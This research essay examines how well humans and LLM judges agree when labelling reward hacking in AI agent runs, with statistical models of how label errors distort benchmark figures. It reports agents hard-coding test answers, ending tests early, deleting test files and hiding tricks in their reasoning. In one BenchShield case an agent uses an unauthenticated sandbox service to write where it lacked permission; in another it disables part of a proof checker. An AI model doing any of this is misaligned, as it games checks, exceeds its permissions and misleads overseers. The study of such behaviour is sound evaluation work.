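Failure mode has more categories than risk source, but adjusting for chance hardly narrows the gap in agreement between them. Li and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on failure mode to categories with similar meanings. The annotation rules may also contribute. For risk source, annotators choose the earliest factor that made the situation unsafe, which they can look for by reading the transcript in order. For failure mode, they choose the dominant unsafe behaviour, so they have to weigh behaviours against each other. They can give only one label per question, so two annotators who notice the same two failures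 may still give different labels if they disagree about which is dominant.

The sample is small. If the three students' judgments of one trajectory count as a single observation, the 17-percentage-point gap is only about two standard errors.

The review before release suggests that some of the final labels have defensible alternatives. Reviewers changed about 13% of the failure-mode labels, but the students' labels differed from the final ones 33% of the time. For risk source the two figures are much closer, at 13% and 15%. The reviewers only had to decide whether the trajectory supported the existing label, whereas the students had to choose a label themselves. If two failure modes fit, a reviewer will often accept the existing label even though a student may well pick the other.

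All 50 trajectories were already known to be unsafe, so the students could only disagree about how to classify them. In the reinforcement-learning study, most of the disagreement seems to have been about whether an episode contained a hack at all. ATBench's reviewers changed only five of its 1,000 safe-or-unsafe verdicts, but that result may not carry over to ordinary runs. Li and colleagues generated safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario, with the agent either handling the risk properly or falling for it, and this probably made the verdicts unusually clear.

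ATBench also has a category that fits the agent in the maze, "inefficient or wasteful execution", which covers agents that complete a task correctly but waste a lot of time, computation or money. An annotator could apply it to the 30-step route without deciding whether the cause was poor skill, a careless reward or a wrong goal, but would still have to decide how much waste is too much. The same route might also count as "flawed planning or reasoning", another of the 14 failure modes.

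## Where do raters disagree about language-model agents?

Akter and colleagues' experts labelled Atari games, mazes and simulated bodies, whereas agents built on language models write programs, run experiments and use websites. Researchers have measured agreement about these agents between people, between LLM judges, and between an LLM judge and a person. Only the figures for agreement between people show directly whether other experts would reproduce a benchmark's labels, and few such figures exist.

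### People compared with people

The highest figure comes from a study of chat answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model with a deliberately flawed reward. One LLM judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second added a bonus if the answer contained a feature the researchers had chosen in advance, such as a closing remark praising the answer. In six of eight training runs, the model learned to collect the bonus while its rubric score fell or stopped improving.

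Five of the paper's authors then checked whether people could see these shortcuts. They rated 120 answers from four of the runs, taking ten from before each run began to hack, ten from around that point and ten from after it. A rating of 0 meant the shortcut was absent, 1 that it was weak or occasional, and 2 that it had become a stable, dominant strategy. The raters saw the definition of the shortcut but not the reward, the training step or one another's ratings.

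The five raters had an average weighted kappa of 0.874 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.897. All five gave the same rating to 85 of the 120 answers (71%), and at least four did so for 101. In 34 of the 35 answers they disagreed on, the ratings were only one step apart.

The weighting raises kappa here, because this version penalises a two-step disagreement four times as heavily as a one-step disagreement, and two-step disagreements hardly ever occurred. Pairs of raters gave exactly the same rating 85.1% of the time. If all three ratings were equally common, ordinary kappa would be (0.851 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333), or about 0.78, which is still good agreement. It would be lower if the ratings were less evenly spread. Agreement would also remain good if the ratings were converted to yes-or-no labels. The five raters are split on 17 of the 120 answers if any visible shortcut counts as a hack, and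 on 19 if only a dominant one counts.

But these raters belonged to the team that chose the shortcuts and wrote the rubric. They had also practised on a separate set of examples, and they may have shared an understanding of borderline cases that the written definitions don't convey. The audit is good evidence that Wang and colleagues applied their own scale consistently. Testing whether the rubric works for others would require raters who had no part in writing it.

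The authors also had an easier question than raters of reward hacking usually face. They knew which shortcut to look for, and they judged how visible it was, not whether the answer was a hack. They didn't have to work out what the designer wanted, because they had designed the flaw themselves. This removed two of the sources of disagreement described earlier, missing evidence and different values, and left only the vague boundary between adjacent levels, which accounted for almost all of their disagreements.

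Outside annotators agreed much less about agents that browse the web. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, had at least two of them judge each of 106 runs, after practice on ten others. The annotators answered two questions about each run:

- The outcome label records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.
- The process label records how well the agent carried out the steps, making allowance for obstacles it couldn't control. Annotators gave a score from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.8 or more counted as a success.

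Annotators agreed less on an agent's process than on its outcome, with a kappa of 0.36 to 0.45 for process and 0.53 to 0.57 for outcome. An agent that finds the right product but can't add it to the basket because of a login page fails on outcome and gets full marks for process.

This gap matters for reward hacking, even though the raters weren't labeling it. A successful reward hack typically combines a good measured outcome with a bad process, so a rater looking for one has to judge the process, which is harder than judging the outcome.

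Prevalence doesn't explain the gap, because the annotators passed roughly a fifth of the runs on each question, as implied by the error rates that Rosset and colleagues publish for their automated verifier. One likely cause is the cut-off, since scores of 0.78 and 0.82 are almost the same but produce opposite labels. Another is that annotators have to judge fault when they assign the process label. Under the guidelines, they excuse an agent if no search result meets the user's criteria, but penalise it for giving up after one failed attempt. If an agent searches once, finds nothing and stops, an annotator has to guess whether a second search would have helped.

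Outcome labels also leave room for judgment. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that is asked where NeurIPS 2025 is taking place and omits the secondary venue in Mexico City. Another agent books a table through OpenTable when the user had named a different service. The researchers' rule is to focus on the user's main intention, which probably makes the second run a success, but a user with loyalty points at the service they named might disagree.

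Some of the disagreement came from oversight. After recording their own answers, the annotators saw the automated verifier's verdict and reasoning, and they changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments. Nearly all of the changes were from success to failure, after the verifier's reasoning revealed a mistake the annotator had missed. A few annotators may have deferred to the verifier. Even so, two people who share a definition can easily disagree about a long run because only one of them noticed the crucial step.

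BenchShield had three human raters for every coding-agent trajectory. Zheng and colleagues write that they report agreement before adjudication, but their paper contains no such figure, so users of the benchmark can't tell how many disputes adjudication settled.

### Judges compared with judges

Agreement between LLM judges is cheaper to measure, and the samples are larger. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave seven agents the job of building prediction models from tables of synthetic data. An agent could score its work on a public test set as often as it liked. The researchers later scored the final version on hidden data. Each of the three tasks contained a shortcut that raised only the public score:

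- In the entity-overlap task, each row belongs to an entity, such as a customer or a device. Every entity has its own offset, which shifts the number to be predicted and can't be worked out from the other columns. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test set, so an agent can capture the offset by averaging an entity's training values. The hidden data contains only new entities, for which there is nothing to average.
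- In the near-duplicate task, each public test row has four near-copies in the training data with exactly the same target value. Copying that value gives the right answer. The hidden rows have no copies.
- In the no-signal task, the labels are coin flips, so no honest method can beat 50% except by luck. An agent can push its public score higher only by fitting the particular labels in the test set, either by reading them or by trying many models and keeping the best.

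Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged 1,258 runs using the agent's code, a record of its actions, and its public and hidden scores. They gave the same verdict on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.872, but agreement varied a lot by task.

| Task | Runs | Flagged by Claude | Flagged by GPT | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity overlap | 418 | 339 | 351 | 96.7% | 0.887 |
| Near-duplicates | 420 | 301 | 308 | 97.6% | 0.941 |
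| No signal | 420 | 49 | 88 | 86.4% | 0.521 |

Hacks were rarer in the no-signal task, which by itself tends to lower kappa. But the judges also disagreed on more runs there (57, compared with 14 and 10 in the other two tasks), so the rarity of hacks doesn't fully explain the lower kappa.

Prasad and colleagues report that both judges flagged 41 of the no-signal runs. With the totals above, that is enough to rebuild the table.

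| | GPT: hack | GPT: clean | Claude's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude: hack** | 41 | 8 | 49 |
| **Claude: clean** | 47 | 324 | 371 |
| **GPT's total** | 88 | 332 | 420 |

The rebuilt counts are approximate. They give 55 disagreements instead of 57 and a kappa of 0.53 instead of 0.521, probably because the judges could also answer "unclear".

Most of the disagreements are over runs that GPT flagged and Claude did not. GPT flagged 39 more runs than Claude, so the two had to disagree on at least 39. Given how many runs each judge flagged, kappa can't exceed about 0.67. A difference in how readily the judges flag runs therefore accounts for about 70% of the disagreements, and the other 16 have some other cause. Prasad and colleagues likewise conclude that the judges tolerated different amounts of noise.

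The smallest version of the task has 100 rows, with 20 in the public test set. A model that guesses at random has about a 6% chance of getting at least 14 of those 20 right. If an agent tries 20 unrelated models, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will do that well. The agent is instructed to keep any change that improves the score, so it keeps that model and reports 70% accuracy on data that nobody can predict. On the hidden data, accuracy falls to about 50%.

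It is hard to tell whether this is reward hacking or bad luck with a small sample. The judges' prompt counts "ordinary optimization" as reward hacking if it leaves a gap between public and hidden scores, but it sets no minimum size for the gap. Reading the submitted program is little help either, because in all 41 runs that both judges flagged, the evidence was in the course of the run and not in any visibly improper line of code. The steps that the judges cited covered a median of 52% of the interaction, compared with 31% for flagged runs across all three tasks.

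Adding a minimum gap to the prompt would probably raise kappa and might be sensible, but it wouldn't settle whether an agent that overfits by accident while following its instructions belongs in the same category as one that copies the answers.

The high kappas on the other two tasks also deserve some caution, because the researchers' prompt tells the judges which shortcut each task contains. Without being told, raters might well disagree about whether entity overlap is a shortcut. If a shop wants to predict how much its existing customers will spend next month, each customer's past average is a good predictor. Using it is a mistake only if the model also has to work for new customers. In half of the runs, the agents' instructions did not say that the model had to work for new entities. The sample log in those instructions even includes the entry "try target mean by group".

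In the other half of the runs, the agents' instructions explicitly ruled out gains from entity overlap and duplication. An agent that used the shortcut anyway was breaking a stated rule, so calling its behaviour a hack is much easier to defend. Yet the judges' kappa was about the same in both halves (0.857 without the rule and 0.885 with it). Their agreement reflects the clarity of the judges' instructions rather than the agents'.

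Prasad and colleagues also ran a third judge, GLM-5.2, whose developer had no models among the agents. Its labels agreed with GPT's at a kappa of 0.93 and with Claude's at 0.87. This is evidence that the judges weren't simply favouring their own developers' agents. The agreement doesn't test the definition, because all three judges used the same one.

### Judges compared with people

In the same study, Prasad and colleagues compared the two judges with 31 human labels, mostly for difficult runs. After they removed unclear verdicts, 25 remained, and each judge matched the human label on 19. The judges agreed on 23 runs, and their shared verdict matched the human label on 18 of those (78%) and contradicted it on the other five.

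With so few runs, the 95% interval around 78% is about 58% to 90%, and the judges would probably match the person more often on ordinary runs. The audit also can't settle which judge has the better threshold, because the figures imply that the judges disagreed on only two of the 25 runs and that each matched the person's label on one of them. But the five runs where the judges agreed with each other and not with the person are a reason not to treat agreement between judges as a substitute for checking their labels with people.

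A study of coding agents shows how much the result depends on the question raters are asked. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) counted a program as a hack only if it contained one of three known tricks (such as a command that ends the test program before any test can fail), passed the ordinary tests, and failed a stricter evaluation in which the tricks don't work. They inspected 400 such programs and confirmed that all of them were hacks.

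That is an impressive result for a narrow label. The result covers only programs the rule already flagged, so it can't show how many hacks the rule missed. Hu and colleagues note that some of their models also hard-coded answers to the tests, which the rule doesn't cover.

They then asked whether the agent's written reasoning in 491 confirmed hacks acknowledged the trick, hid it or disguised it as something legitimate, a question that takes more judgement. Three LLM judges labelled all 491, and one person, working blind, labelled a random 150. In the table, "deceptive" covers both "hid" and "disguised". The last column shows how many of the 150 each judge called deceptive, estimated from the published agreement and kappa.

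| Rater | Called deceptive | Agreement with the person | κ | Deceptive among the 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.1% of 491 | 93.3% | 0.829 | about 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.8% of 491 | 89.3% | 0.739 | about 49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% of 491 | 87.3% | 0.699 | about 52 |
| Person | 24.0% of 150 | | | 36 |

The last column suggests that sampling doesn't explain the gap between the 35.4% and the 24.0%, even though they describe different sets of runs. GPT-5.5 seems to have called about 35% of the smaller set deceptive as well. It flagged around 17 runs that the person didn't, while the person flagged only one or two that it didn't. With those totals, kappa could be no higher than about 0.75, so GPT-5.5's 0.70 is close to the maximum. As in the no-signal task, the raters mostly agreed about which runs were the worst but differed over how bad a run had to be before they flagged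 it.

Raters may disagree about the "hides" label partly because it covers any reasoning that leaves the trick out, and the agents were told to keep their reasoning brief. An agent might write two lines about an ordinary algorithm and then submit a program that ends the tests early. Raters can differ on whether that is concealment or just a short note that omits something, because the text alone doesn't show whether the agent meant to mislead anyone.

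The three judges agreed with one another on 93.3% to 97.1% of the runs, depending on the pair. GPT-5.5 and Gemini therefore matched every other judge more often than they matched the person. If Hu and colleagues had only compared the judges with one another, they wouldn't have noticed that all three called more runs deceptive than the person did. But one human rater isn't enough to tell whether the judges were too suspicious or the person was unusually forgiving.

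Model judges can look better when researchers compare them with combined human labels, which are usually less noisy than one person's. The verifier that Rosset and colleagues built had a kappa of 0.58 with their outside annotators' combined labels on outcome and 0.43 on process. They conclude that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but this comparison slightly favors the verifier. The human figures show the same gap between outcome and process, which suggests that process is harder for both people and models to judge.

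In BenchShield, Zheng and colleagues asked a language model to judge runs for reward hacking from the task description, the agent's transcript and the result, without the scoring system's records. Its verdicts were right 36% of the time, worse than guessing. By majority vote over three attempts on each run, it missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the clean runs.

Zheng and colleagues infer that transcripts don't contain enough evidence. This is probably true of some runs, but it can't fully explain the result. On a balanced sample, a judge with no useful evidence would still be right about half the time, while these error rates would give a kappa of about −0.28, which is worse than chance. Something seems to have biased the judge towards the wrong answers. Perhaps many of the honest runs looked suspicious because their tasks were easy to exploit, or perhaps the judge used a different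 definition of a hack.

### Tasks with faulty tests

Disagreement sometimes comes from the task itself. Gabor and colleagues call nine of the 154 coding problems in their EvilGenie benchmark ambiguous. In some, the tests accept only one of several correct outputs, and in others, a test contradicts the problem statement. When the expected output is arbitrary, an agent can hardly pass without hard-coding the answer or changing the tests.

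Three commercial coding agents hard-coded answers in 9 of their 27 runs on ambiguous problems, compared with 4 of 435 runs on the rest. Calling all 9 runs cheating would be misleading. An agent that solves the problem properly and then adds a special case to pass a faulty test has arguably done what the designer wanted, while an agent that only looks up the expected outputs has not, though both may get the same score.

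LLM judges had trouble with the same problems. Gabor and colleagues compared GPT-5's verdicts with human review on 308 submissions from two of the agents. GPT-5 made one error on the 290 submissions for unambiguous problems and four on the 18 for ambiguous ones. Gabor and colleagues accept that there was a reasonable argument for nearly all of its verdicts on the ambiguous problems. The human reviewers read only runs that some detector had flagged, plus a few spot checks, so GPT-5 may have made more errors on the unambiguous problems than the one they found.

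In one disputed case, the tests required a different number of decimal places for each answer. The agent's program calculated the right number, compared it with a hard-coded list of known answers and printed as many digits as the test required. A judge could reasonably object to the list, but the human reviewers decided that the program was only formatting a correct answer. In two other cases, GPT-5 missed hacks on a problem with a wrong test. The judge never sees the tests, so a program written to satisfy the wrong test would have looked like an honest mistake. Showing the tests to the judge might resolve those two cases, but not the disagreement about decimal places.

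Repairing a faulty test is just as hard to label. An agent that rewrites the test to accept every correct output has fixed a bug, but it has also tampered with its own grading. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that this could reasonably count as harmless or even desirable. A rubric that forbids any change to the test files would produce consistent labels here, but it would put a useful repair in the same category as sabotage.

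### The behaviours that keep causing disputes

The same few kinds of behaviour cause trouble in several of these studies, and benchmark developers have settled them in different ways.

| Behaviour | How developers have labelled it |
|---|---|
| An exploit that fails | Zheng and colleagues count the attempt |
| Reading forbidden answers but not using them in the final program | Prasad and colleagues record it as a concern but label the run clean |
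| Choosing the best of many models until the public score is misleading | Prasad and colleagues count it if the hidden score shows the gap |
| A partial solution that happens to suit the tests | Gabor and colleagues call it misaligned but not a hack |
| Deleting the test files after passing | Gabor and colleagues call it misaligned but not a hack |

One run in BenchShield shows why raters disagree about failed attempts. The task was to plan a city layout for the game Civilization VI, and the agent didn't have permission to write to the folder for graded answers. It found that the service controlling its sandbox accepted commands without a password, and used that service to put its answer in the folder. The scoring program rejected the file, and the agent received no reward. Zheng and colleagues still classify this as a violation, because their rule covers attempts.

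Two people might agree about everything that happened in this run and still give it opposite labels. Someone removing inflated scores from a leaderboard could ignore it, since its score is accurate, but someone measuring how often agents try to get round restrictions would have to count it.

Abandoned exploits raise a similar problem. In another BenchShield run, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each proof. It tried to tamper with saved files from an earlier build, abandoned that approach, and then switched off part of the proof checker. The second exploit makes the run easy to label. If the agent had written a genuine proof instead, raters would have had to decide whether the earlier attempt to cheat still counted. Under the rule that Prasad and colleagues gave their judges, the run would probably be "clean", because the rule concerns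 only what the agent finally submits.

Partial solutions probably matter most among these categories, because they can be so common. On EvilGenie's 145 unambiguous problems, Anthropic's Claude Code hard-coded answers three times. In another 30 runs, it wrote what Gabor and colleagues call a heuristic solution, such as a program that solves small inputs properly but returns a fixed answer for large ones. They concede that such a program might be a reasonable best effort when the agent can't find a full solution. Counting heuristic solutions as hacks raises Claude Code's hacking rate on these problems from 2% to 23%.

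## How much does disagreement distort a benchmark's numbers?

Raters who agree on what counts as a hack still make mistakes, and a simple model shows what those mistakes do to a benchmark's figures. Suppose a share π of the trajectories really contain hacks. Each rater mislabels any given trajectory with probability $e$, whether it is a hack or clean, and one rater's mistakes have no connection with another's. A rater flags the hacks they get right and the clean runs they get wrong, so the share they flag is

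$$p = \pi(1-e) + (1-\pi)e = \pi + (1-2\pi)e$$

Two raters disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability $2e(1-e)$. If their labels were unrelated, they would disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. Kappa is one minus the ratio of the two:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{e(1-e)}{p(1-p)}$$

Papers report κ and not $e$, but the equation also works in the other direction:

$$e(1-e) = \frac{(1-\kappa)\,\pi(1-\pi)}{1-(1-\kappa)(1-2\pi)^2}$$

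With π = 0.20 and κ = 0.756, the right-hand side is 0.0428, which makes $e$ about 4.5%.

A perfect detector would flag every hack and nothing else. If one rater's labels serve as the reference, the detector's measured precision is $1-e$ and its measured recall is $\pi(1-e)/p$, because the rater's mistakes are counted as the detector's.

| True prevalence | κ | Rater's error rate | Perfect detector's precision | Perfect detector's recall |
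|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.756 | 4.5% | 95.5% | 84.2% |
| 4% | 0.756 | 1.2% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| 15% | 0.52 | 8.8% | 91.2% | 64.7% |

Akter and colleagues report a kappa of 0.756 for objective misalignment, which made up about 4% of their episodes, so the second row is closest to their study. The 0.52 comes from the two LLM judges on BaitBench's task with no signal. Those judges flagged runs at very different rates, which the model doesn't allow for, so the third row only illustrates what a kappa of that size can mean.

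### Why recall suffers most

If 40 of 1,000 trajectories are hacks, as in the second row, a rater who errs 1.2% of the time will on average miss about half a hack and wrongly flag 11 or 12 of the 960 clean runs. The reference labels then mark about 51 runs as hacks, of which about 39.5 are real. The perfect detector flags every real hack, but its measured recall is only about 77% because it doesn't flag the mislabeled clean runs.

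When hacks are rarer, there are more clean runs for the rater to mislabel as hacks. If the rater in the second row erred as often as the one in the first, the detector's recall would be only 47% and kappa would fall to 0.43. A kappa of 0.756 therefore implies more accurate raters when the category is rare than when it is common, but recall is still less trustworthy for the rare category.

This assumes the raters make both kinds of mistake equally often. With million-character transcripts, they may be more likely to overlook a hack than to imagine one. Suppose they never flag a clean run but each overlooks 24% of the hacks. At 4% prevalence, kappa is again 0.756, but a perfect detector now has 100% recall and 76% precision. F1 is about 0.87 in both cases. When hacks are rare, kappa is a fair guide to the total distortion, but it doesn't show whether the label errors lower precision, recall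 or both.

### What voting can and can't fix

A majority of three raters is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong:

$$e_{\text{maj}} = 3e^2(1-e) + e^3$$

With majority labels, the error rate in the first row falls from 4.5% to about 0.6%, and the perfect detector's recall rises from 84% to 98%. In the third row, the error rate falls from 8.8% to 2.2%, and recall rises to 89%. If raters' mistakes are independent, majority labels can be very good even when kappa is mediocre.

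Raters who work from the same rubric can make the same mistakes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 trajectories contain hacks, and in 40 of those the agent hard-codes the expected answers. The rubric forbids "interfering with the tests", and all three raters take this to mean editing the test files. They label the 40 clean, make no other mistakes and agree on everything. Kappa is 1, but the reported hacking rate is 16% instead of 20%. Majority voting doesn't correct the error, and neither would adding more raters who read the rubric the same way.

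Most projects probably have a mix of shared and individual mistakes. Throughout the next table, each rater mislabels 4.5% of trajectories and the true prevalence is 20%. Only the share of mistakes that all three raters make together varies.

| Share of mistakes in common | κ | Majority's error rate | Perfect detector's recall against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.756 | 0.6% | 98% |
| Half | 0.88 | 2.4% | 91% |
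| All | 1.00 | 4.5% | 84% |

In these benchmarks, the majority labels get worse as kappa rises. Choosing between the first two by kappa would mean picking the one with four times as many wrong labels. This happens because kappa registers only the mistakes that raters make separately, which are the ones that voting removes. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels produced by people and models together, therefore treats agreement as a sign of either a correct label or a shared bias, and keeps both possibilities open as new judgments come in.

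How often mistakes coincide is easier to study in language models than in experts. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine LLM judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\bar\rho$, a panel of $k$ judges is worth roughly this many independent ones:

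$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho}$$

The correlation between the judges' errors on the main dataset was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of those apparent errors may be mistakes in the crowd's labels, which were used to score the judges.

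Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters, but the majority of the same crowd defined the right answer, so a misreading that most people shared couldn't count as an error. Kohli also drew labels at random from the crowd's totals instead of following particular people across items. The estimate doesn't show whether three experts trained on one rubric share mistakes.

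More accurate judges can have more errors in common. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three frontier models from different companies which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% if the errors had been independent, so the correlation removed most of the benefit of having three judges. It also made the judges look more reliable. If the better response came first in half the pairs, these figures imply a kappa of about 0.87 between two of the judges, compared with 0.71 for equally accurate judges with independent errors.

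Neither study used reward-hacking labels, so the exact correlations may not carry over to them.

### Correcting a hacking rate

Rater error also changes the reported prevalence of hacks. In the model, the reported rate exceeds the true rate by $(1-2\pi)e$, which matters most when hacks are rare. If 0.7% of runs contain hacks, as METR found on its broader suite, a rater who mislabels 1% of runs would report a rate of about 1.7%.

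If the error rates are known, this bias can be undone. Let $q_1$ be the sensitivity (another name for recall) and $q_0$ the specificity, the share of clean runs labelled clean. Then

$$p = q_1\pi + (1-q_0)(1-\pi) = (q_0+q_1-1)\,\pi + (1-q_0)$$

and solving for π gives

$$\hat\pi = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the derivation above.

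The experts in Akter and colleagues' study found hacking in 21.3% of episodes, with an overall kappa of 0.847. If that kappa measures agreement on whether there was a hack, the simple model implies an error rate of about 2.6% for each expert. If the 21.3% came from one expert per episode, the corrected rate is (0.213 + 0.974 − 1)/(0.974 + 0.974 − 1), or 19.7%. If it came from a majority of three, the corrected rate is 21.2%. Independent mistakes barely affect the figure in either case, but the formula can't correct for mistakes the experts share.

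The correction can be much larger for automatic detectors. Akter and colleagues' detector catches 81.7% of hacks and wrongly flags about 6% of clean episodes. If it flagged 10% of the episodes in a new collection, the corrected hack rate would be about 5%. If it flagged 5%, the corrected rate would be negative, because the detector should flag about 6% of episodes even in a collection with no hacks. A negative rate would mean that either the collection has almost no hacks or the detector behaves differently on it.

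Correcting for disagreement also substantially changes Hu and colleagues' figures for deceptive reasoning. GPT-5.5 flagged 35.4% of cases as deceptive. Judged by the human rater's labels, it caught nearly all the deceptive cases but wrongly flagged about 15% of the rest. Adjusting for these errors lowers its rate to about 25%, close to the human rater's 24%. This adjustment takes the human rater's standard as correct, so if the rater was too lenient, the corrected rate will be too low.

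The formula works badly when the judge is poor or has been checked on only a few items. Its denominator, $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ (Youden's J), is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. A small J magnifies every error in the inputs. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a case where the specificity was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of LLM judges checking agents that handle customer transactions, the judge caught about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. By the paper's rough calculation, a reported defect rate of 10% could then mean a true rate from 29% to 56%. In one setting the judge flagged nothing, so no formula could recover the true rate from its verdicts.

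A rate can also be nearly right even when many of the labels behind it are wrong. The judge in the recommender study made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives. The false positives offset half of the false negatives, so the estimated rate was only 4 percentage points too low. That is tolerable for a prevalence figure, but all 24 errors affect the result when someone uses the labels to score a detector.

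### When the wrong detector wins

Researchers often hope that label errors hurt all detectors equally and so leave the ranking intact. In the simple model this is true of accuracy. A gap in accuracy shrinks by a factor of $1-2e$, so 10 points become about 9 when $e$ is 4.5%. It shrinks more for recall, and the order can change. If a detector's true recall is $r$ and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean runs, its expected recall against one rater's labels is

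$$r_{\text{measured}} = w\,r + (1-w)\,f, \qquad w = \frac{\pi(1-e)}{p}$$

Here $w$ is the perfect detector's measured recall from the first table. In the third row it is 0.647, so a real gap of 10 points between two detectors with the same $f$ is measured as 6.5. Sampling noise could easily hide a gap that small in a small benchmark.

The second term makes a reversal possible. Suppose one detector catches 80% of hacks and wrongly flags 2% of clean runs, and another catches 78% and wrongly flags 10%. Their measured recalls are 52.5% and 54.0%. The second detector's is higher because more of its false alarms fall on clean runs that the rater also mislabelled as hacks. Its precision would still be much worse, so the reversal misleads only readers who look at recall alone.

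Mistakes that a detector shares with the raters can reverse a benchmark's ranking. In the earlier example, the raters labelled 40 of the 200 hacks clean. Detector A flags all 200 hacks and nothing else. Detector B misses the same kind of hack as the raters, so it flags 150 of the 160 they caught and none of the other 40.

| | True precision | True recall | True F1 | Measured precision | Measured recall | Measured F1 |
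|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 80% | 100% | 0.89 |
| Detector B | 100% | 75% | 0.86 | 100% | 94% | 0.97 |

*AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a way to decide whether a model can replace human annotators, acknowledges that this limits every test that uses human labels as its reference. It is a particular worry for LLM judges prompted with the raters' rubric, because the rubric's ambiguities may affect them too.

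Ranking agents by how often they hack depends on a different assumption, that the judge is equally accurate on every agent. If it is, the measured gap between two agents is J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) times the true gap, so it is smaller but in the same direction. Suppose instead that agent A hacks in 20% of runs and agent B in 16%, but A hides its hacks better. A judge that catches 70% of A's hacks and 95% of B's, and wrongly flags 2% of clean runs for both, would report 15.6% for A and 16.9% for B, reversing their order. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with one average sensitivity for both agents would widen this mistaken gap, because the correction divides it by J.

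*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows with real data that judges' errors can reverse the ranking of two models. Two LLM judges marked both models' answers to biology questions, and both were much worse at marking the answers of one model, which was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other. The raw verdicts put that model 11.5 or 12.7 points behind, depending on the judge. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 21.8 or 33.0 points behind. All four confidence intervals excluded zero. A different correction, which used separate human labels for each model, put the more accurate model ahead but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points.

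BaitBench shows less distortion for reward hacking. On the task with no signal, Prasad and colleagues' Claude judge flagged eight of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 60 runs and seven of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, while the GPT judge flagged 12 and 14. The order of the two models changes, but they are only one or two runs apart under either judge. The judges disagree more about Gemini 3 Flash, with hacking rates of 13% under one and 33% under the other. Over all three tasks, however, the large differences between agents remain under both judges, and the judges rank the seven agents in the same order, except that the Claude judge has the two Gemini models tied.

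Using several judges doesn't by itself make a comparison more reliable. Hossain and colleagues ran two significance tests on the votes of ten LLM judges, one treating every vote as separate evidence and the other treating each pair of responses as a single observation. In up to 28% of resampled comparisons, the difference was significant only under the first test.

### When neither label is wrong

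Some trajectories, such as a partial solution that happens to satisfy the tests, may not have a true label, although this section has so far assumed that they all do. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call a rating task indeterminate if more than one answer can be correct. They separate three sources of variation in the labels: real differences in interpretation, slips of attention, and arbitrary choices between answers that both seem reasonable when the form accepts only one.

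That last source of disagreement can look like error. Suppose 15% of trajectories are clear hacks, 75% are clearly clean, and 10% could go either way. Two careful raters agree on which trajectories belong in each group, but they have to label every one "hack" or "clean", so each picks at random for the ambiguous ones. Their kappa is 0.84. Fitting the simple model to their labels would give an error rate of about 2.6% and a true prevalence of about 18%. But neither rater has made a mistake, and the prevalence could be anywhere from 15% to 25%, because nobody has decided how to count the ambiguous trajectories.

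Forced choices can also make a good judge score poorly. If people tend to label doubtful cases "clean" and a model tends to label them "hack", the two will often disagree even if they recognise the same ambiguities. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The usual method, which compares each judge with a single correct label, selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed several reasonable answers. Toxicity is probably more open to interpretation than tampering with a test file, so the effect on reward-hacking labels may be smaller, except in categories such as objective misalignment.

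### Is human agreement a ceiling?

The argument that human agreement is a ceiling on a program's score is intuitive. If two experts agree on 91% of trajectories, the remaining 9% seem unpredictable, so a program that scores above 91% must be fitting noise.

The flaw is that both experts' mistakes lower their agreement with each other, while only one expert's mistakes lower that expert's agreement with a perfect detector. In the first row of the table, where each expert errs 4.5% of the time, the two experts match on 91.4% of trajectories, and the perfect detector matches either of them on 95.5%. Kappa is 0.756 between the experts and 0.87 between the detector and one expert. The detector's measured score still has a ceiling, but it is higher than the agreement between experts, and higher still when the detector is scored against a majority label.

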